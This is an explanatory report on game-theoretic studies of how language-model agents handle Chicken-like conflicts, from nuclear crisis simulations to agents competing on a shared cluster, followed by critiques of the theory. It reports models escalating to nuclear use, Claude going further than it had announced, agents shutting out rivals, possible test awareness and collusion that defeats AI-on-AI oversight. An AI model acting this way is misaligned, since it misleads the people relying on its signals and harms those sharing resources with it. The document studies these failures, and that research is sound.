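The announcements matched the actions about 70% of the time. Gemini's matched only half the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels Claude went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent that learned to trust Claude's announcements in minor confrontations would therefore have underestimated how far it would go in more serious ones.

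Threats seldom made the other side back down. After 268 moves that threatened or used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time after moves at or above the level of limited nuclear strikes. In the theory of commitment, an agent should swerve if it believes its opponent will dare, but these threats did not bind the side that made them, and the few that worked mostly came from a side that had already shown it would follow through.

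Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model used was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When the models de-escalated, they did so by using less force.

The design of the games explains some of this stubbornness. Every game ended with a winner, and most ended with one side knocking out the other, so the players had no equivalent of the payoff of 6 that each gets when both swerve. The agents also played for many turns, and conceding could harm a side's reputation. The games are better evidence of how models use and respond to threats than of how often they would crash in Chicken.

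*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models recommend threats when they aren't playing against an opponent. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 asked how far a state should escalate. In those, each of eight models recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, they chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of responses and nuclear use in less than 2%.

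The models were therefore much more willing to threaten than to act. If Payne's results carry over, this is dangerous, because opponents in that study usually responded to nuclear threats without backing down. An agent that never meant to carry out its threat could end up in a worse conflict than if it had made no threat. However, the two studies used different versions of some models and very different tasks, and nobody in Jensen's scenarios could respond to the threat.

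The recommendations were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. When a crash would be severe, an agent can dare safely only if it is nearly certain that its opponent will yield, and it can't be that certain about an opponent whose advice changes this often.

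### Copies and mixed pairs

Most of the GT-HarmBench results come from pairing two copies of the same model. GT-HarmBench also estimates results for mixed pairs by recombining the answers that each model had already given. In these estimates, the average score fell by 13 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma but by only 1 point in Chicken.

On average, scores in Chicken changed little when models played with other partners instead of copies of themselves, but some individual scores changed more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8 points lower with other partners, while Qwen3 8B scored 19 points higher. A crash happens only when both agents dare, so a reckless model is safer with a cautious partner than with its own copy. When only one agent dares, it gets 7 and its cautious partner gets 2.

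This calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way whoever it faces. None of the models knew anything about its opponent, so none could take advantage of a cautious one. In Payne's games, where each side could see how the other had behaved, the opponent mattered a great deal. Three pairs played the same scenario about the credibility of an alliance:

| Pair | Highest level of escalation | Length |
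|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signalling, with no weapons used | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 16 turns |

The restraint that GPT-5.2 showed against itself did not protect it from a more aggressive opponent. Models did not always show restraint against copies of themselves, either. In another scenario, two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Each result comes from a single game, so they show that behaviour can depend on the opponent but not how large the effect usually is.

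### Wording and deadlines

Rewording a scenario can change a model's choice even if the game stays the same. When GT-HarmBench added numerical payoffs to its stories, scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and pairs reached a pure equilibrium 7.7 points more often. The numbers seem to have made several models, including the GPT-5 family, focus more on their own payoffs.

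The researchers then removed the stories and showed the models only a payoff table. Claude Opus 4.5 had cooperated with its copy in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories but never did with the table alone. In Chicken, its score rose from 92% to 94%. The average score across models fell by 47 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rose by 2 points in Chicken.

This difference makes sense if most models swerve out of caution. Without the story, defection is plainly the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Chicken's payoff table still includes a disastrous outcome that swerving avoids. But the average again hides large changes in individual models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 38 points higher without the stories, and Llama 3.2 3B scored 47 points lower.

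Jensen and colleagues found that which state a model advised affected its recommendations more than added pressure did. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points for any model.

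Deadlines had a much larger effect in Payne's games. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and typically escalated no further than nuclear signalling. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and typically went as far as threatening all-out nuclear attack. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

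The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the change is a reason not to judge an agent by its behaviour in long, open-ended interactions. A single irreversible game of Chicken gives each agent only one chance to act, so it is more like the last turn before a deadline than an early turn in a long crisis.

### Real stakes and newer models

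Nobody was at risk in any of these tests, and a model that detected this might have behaved differently. GT-HarmBench checked for this by having a model read 2,666 samples of reasoning. It flagged only 0.34% of them as cases where the tested model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and only summaries of the reasoning were available for half of the ten models.

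A larger difference between the tests is whether the model gives advice or does a job. In GT-HarmBench and in Jensen's study, the models recommended an action to someone else. Anthropic's agents had tools, a long task and no warning of a conflict, and the experiment was inspired by behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use. A model that recommends swerving when it reads about Chicken may still dare when it doesn't realise that it is playing. Anthropic's experiment is therefore the best guide to what agents would do on a shared cluster, and its results are the least reassuring of the tests that allowed mutual restraint.

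Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested, and the trend across models is only partly clear. Mythos 5 made peace far more often than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Luna showed strong mutual restraint in the one-shot games of Sinishaw and colleagues. In GT-HarmBench, four of the five models with the lowest rates of mutual swerving were small. These results suggest that more capable models will recognize more of the conflicts they are in and find more ways to resolve them.

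But capability can also make an agent better at winning. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often shut out their rivals before making peace, so they were not better than the others in every respect. A more capable agent may also be better at recognising and exploiting an opponent that always swerves.

These tests are also too small to measure rare crashes. A model that never crashed in the 379 Chicken scenarios could still have a crash rate of up to 0.8%, at 95% confidence. At a million encounters a day, that would be almost 8,000 crashes.

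## What game-theoretic analysis contributes to AI safety

According to game theory, an agent in a game of chicken should dare if it expects its opponent to swerve. Most language models that read about such a conflict swerve anyway, so designers of AI agents may reasonably ask why they should use the theory. Its advocates answer that it explains how well-behaved agents can cause a disaster together and identifies what a designer should change about the situation. Critics think it relies on invented numbers and assumes agents far more consistent than any language model.

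### Two well-behaved agents and a terrible result

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that provide a service together. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about this overall quality. The agents care about it too, but each also has a slight incentive to pick a lower quality than the other. An agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 if it picked the lower quality or plus 2 if both picked the same.

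| Both agents pick | Each gets | An agent that drops by one gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

Wherever they start, each agent gains 1 by undercutting the other, until both pick 0. This is the only equilibrium, and 0 is the only rationalizable choice. Typical learning algorithms that consider only an agent's own payoff would also lead both agents to 0. People therefore get the worst possible service from two agents that want almost exactly what people want. If quality can be set in finer steps, both agents still end up at 0 even when the bonus for picking the lower number is tiny.

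The calculation also suggests two ways to prevent undercutting. The first is to reduce the bonus. An agent that undercuts by one step loses 1 in quality and gains half the bonus, so if the bonus is below 2, undercutting is unprofitable and both agents picking 7 is an equilibrium. The second is to remove the intermediate steps. If the only choices are 0 and 7, an agent that abandons 7 gets 4 instead of 9. In both cases the agents could still get stuck at 0, but they both prefer 7, so a simple message should be enough to get them there.

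### Failures of interest and failures of coordination

In the original version of the service game, a message between the agents would not help. Each agent undercuts even if it knows exactly what the other will do, because its interests are wrong for the task. In Chicken, when two agents crash, each would have swerved if it had known that the other would not. A shared coin flip prevents the crash, but it would not stop the undercutting in the service game. A designer who confuses the two problems may put a lot of effort into the wrong remedy.

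*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives one example of agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, and another of agents whose incentives conflict. In a driving experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Both were trying to let the vehicle through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40. In GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Agreeing on a convention isn't enough in GovSim, because each agent gains by taking more than its share.

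More capable agents will probably coordinate better when they share a goal, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that greater capability may make outcomes worse when their goals differ. The game of Chicken involves both cases, since each agent wants the other to yield but both want to avoid a crash.

### How research agendas use the theory

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to benefit each other. They distinguish it from alignment, the attempt to make an AI system want what its user intends. Alignment concerns a "vertical" relationship, in which the person's wishes come first. Cooperative AI mostly concerns "horizontal" relationships between parties whose wishes all count. They use small games to explain which abilities agents need:

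| Game | Why the players may fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers choose a topic, and one doesn't know which topic the other prefers | A wrong guess about the other's preferences | Understanding |
| Stag Hunt | Uncertainty about which equilibrium the other is aiming for | Communication |
| Chicken | Each has a reason to ignore what the other says | Commitment |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting | Conditional commitment, or institutions that change the game |

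Dafoe and colleagues also found that games of pure conflict, such as chess, accounted for around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers and 2% of those in economics papers. In a two-player game of pure conflict, every equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. Success at chess or Go therefore gave AI researchers no practice with equilibrium selection, the problem that makes Chicken dangerous.

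Jesse Clifton's agenda from the same year, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes as highly relevant, focuses on conflict between powerful AI systems. Suppose two countries would each lose resources worth *c* by fighting over a territory, and both trust a simulator that gives one of them a 70% chance of winning. They could instead hold a lottery for the territory with those odds, and each would save *c*. They might still fight if they didn't trust the simulator, or if the loser of the lottery could refuse to give up the territory. These two obstacles are reasons to research private information and credible commitments.

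*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* relies less on game theory. Besides conflict and failed coordination, it covers collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to, and seven risk factors such as network effects and weak security. It acknowledges in a footnote that describing agents as "selecting" equilibria is contentious, as is assuming that anyone can always identify the right one.

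*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles. The report advises companies that deploy agents to test how those agents behave together, even if each has already passed its own safety evaluation. Most of the measures it describes come from engineering, such as limits on how many agents run at once and barriers that stop a fault from spreading. These can limit the damage from a crash, but they don't determine which agent should yield. The report also says that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than others, and that commercial secrecy makes it difficult to test different companies' agents together.

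### Invented payoffs and missing options

Nobody measured the payoffs in the cluster example, where a late job is worth 2 and a lost night 0 because those numbers make a convenient table. *GT-HarmBench* has the same weakness on a larger scale, since a language model wrote its payoffs. That model also matched each strategic risk to an average of three different games. If one risk can be modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken, an analyst can choose the game that supports the conclusion they wanted.

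Defenders can reply that much of the analysis depends only on the order of the payoffs. Chicken has its two safe equilibria whenever Dare is the better reply to Swerve and Swerve is the better reply to Dare. In a mechanical check of *GT-HarmBench*, 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios had payoffs in the right order. But the exact numbers determine how confident an agent must be that the other will swerve before it dares. Chicken is also the only game in the benchmark where the main score depends on the invented numbers.

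Some measures work in several games. With the payoffs used here, a penalty of more than 2 for the uncooperative action makes cooperation the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, whatever the other player does. A promise that the other player will cooperate can discourage cooperation in Chicken, where the best response to a cooperator is not to cooperate. A designer who doesn't know which game the agents are in should therefore prefer the penalty, if it can be enforced.

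A small table can also mislead by leaving out an option that changes the equilibria. Real agents can often wait or ask a person. Suppose either agent in the cluster example can ask the operator, who then holds both requests and arranges for both jobs to finish by morning. The delay lowers each agent's payoff by *k*, to 6 − *k*. If *k* is less than 4, an agent that expects its opponent to dare does better by asking than by swerving. Neither of the original pure equilibria survives, and in every new pure equilibrium at least one agent asks and neither crashes.

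This is a serious criticism of that table, but a larger table can include the missing option. It also shows that asking works only if the operator can stop both requests. If asking stops only the asking agent's request, it is just another way of swerving, and the other agent can dare and get 7. However, analysts can include only the options they have thought of, and language models with many tools may find others.

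### Agents without the right beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players' beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium are demanding, because each player must know what the other expects. With three or more players, the theorem also requires a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's expectations. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident, but the theorem fails if any of them is dropped. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of this research, ends by expressing "dissatisfaction" with such justifications of Nash equilibrium.

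Aumann and Brandenburger call it "undoubtedly a strong assumption" that players know what others will do. They defend the milder assumption that players know what others *expect*, using the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows these statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. AI agents may fit this example better than people do, because thousands of users can run the same model and anyone can test it. But a model's past behavior is useful to an opponent only if the model keeps behaving the same way.

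*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents can move towards equilibrium behaviour through their own reasoning as they play, without special training. But they have no chance to adjust in a single irreversible game. Reaching an equilibrium isn't always good either, since in the service game the equilibrium is the disastrous outcome.

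A designer can avoid most of this problem with a rule that makes one action best no matter what the other agent does, such as a rule that the cluster rejects conflicting claims. The agents then only have to recognise that action.

### Agents that don't maximise anything consistently

Classical game theory assumes that agents maximise a fixed payoff, which some language models struggle to do. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) lists this assumption among those that limit the theory, and suggests studying strategies that develop together through dialogue. According to *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), tests on an earlier benchmark, GTBench, showed that models depart further from rational play as games become more complex.

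Trivial changes can also affect a model's choice. *GT-HarmBench* includes coordination games in which two players succeed if they pick the same option. With the payoffs shown, models succeeded 85% of the time, but shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated some of the tests five times, the models gave their most common answer in 92% of cases. That would be consistent enough for many purposes, but not for an opponent in Chicken to dare safely when a crash would be severe.

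Game-theoretic predictions are more accurate when models are given only a payoff table. In that format, models chose the equilibrium action in the Prisoner's Dilemma about 91% of the time, but deployed agents rarely see their problems presented that way.

### Whether the theory makes models less cooperative

Showing models numerical payoffs made them more self-interested on average, which raises the worry that training them to think in terms of payoffs would too. *GT-HarmBench* found that arguments about everyone's total welfare were 21 percentage points more common in the models' reasoning when a pair of models reached the best total payoff than when it didn't, and arguments about the worse-off side were 13 points more common. Reasoning about one's own payoff was associated with worse results.

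None of this involved training, and the reasoning may have accompanied the choices without causing them. The effect of displaying payoffs also varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. In any case, a designer can use game theory to write the cluster's rules without mentioning it to the agents. The worry is more serious for proposals that rely on the agents' own strategic reasoning, such as focal points or programs the agents write themselves.

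### Prediction, design and the search for failures

These criticisms affect some uses of the theory much more than others.

| Criticism | Predicting what agents will do | Designing rules | Finding possible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs are invented | Serious | Manageable if the rule works for a wide range of payoffs | Minor if the payoffs are plausible |
| Options are missing | Serious | Serious, because agents may use them to get around the rule | Serious, because they can hide a failure or remove one |
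| Agents lack the right beliefs | Serious | Minor if one action is always best | Minor, because wrong beliefs are one way to fail |
| Models are inconsistent | Serious | Serious until someone tests the rule | Moderate, because some failures have nothing to do with incentives |
| The theory makes models selfish | Minor | Depends on whether the agents see the analysis | Minor |

Game theory is least useful for prediction, but it can sometimes predict the direction of a change even when it gets the starting point wrong. It didn't predict how often models swerve in the Chicken games in *GT-HarmBench*, but it does explain why crashes became more common when each side read that the other would swerve, since a player who expects the other to swerve does better by going straight. Someone who thought of the models simply as cooperative would have expected fewer crashes.

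Conitzer and Oesterheld distinguish prediction from construction. An economist who doesn't control the players wants to know all the equilibria that might occur, while a developer also has to get the players to the same good one. One plausible case is enough to find a failure. The service game shows that nearly perfect alignment of each agent isn't always sufficient, though it doesn't show that such collapses are common.

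### Whether good dispositions would be enough

Developers might instead skip the analysis and train agents to be considerate. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes making powerful systems more cooperative as valuable for anyone who cares about the long-run future. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that learning agents cooperate better in some social dilemmas if they dislike unequal outcomes. It also suggests changing training data to make agents less vengeful and less inclined to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss.

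In Chicken, two agents that each give modest weight to the other's payoff can both swerve without any signal, contract or rule. Suppose an agent values its opponent's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own. If the opponent swerves, swerving is worth 6 + 6*w* to the agent and daring is worth 7 + 2*w*. If *w* is more than 1/4, the agent prefers to swerve whatever its opponent does, and two such agents get 6 each.

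In Battle of the Sexes, players who value each other's payoffs as much as their own find the opera and the football equally good, but they still have to pick the same one. The two driving models had the same difficulty. Good dispositions can remove conflicts of interest, but agents with the same goal may still need a convention to coordinate their choices.

Selfish agents can also easily exploit considerate ones. When *GT-HarmBench* paired different models, the average score across all its games fell by 6 percentage points, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the loss. A developer can train its own agents but not its competitors'. Some safety methods, such as having one AI system look for faults in another, work only if the systems don't cooperate. Waiting for more capable models may not help, since *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that stronger models can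 make collective outcomes worse when resources are scarce.

An experiment could compare the two approaches. Researchers would train some agents to be considerate and leave others as they are, then have both kinds play with and without rules designed using game-theoretic analysis. The games should include Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and the service game, and the opponents should include copies, considerate agents from other developers and selfish agents. Before each test, one group of researchers would predict the results from the payoffs, and another from each model's past behaviour.

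If considerate agents did well everywhere without the rules, developers could reasonably focus on dispositions. The calculations above suggest instead that these agents would avoid crashes with each other but clash over conventions and lose to selfish opponents, in which case they would need both considerate dispositions and rules. To test whether the theory itself does harm, researchers could train one copy of a model on game-theory texts and another on unrelated texts of the same length, and compare how often each dares.
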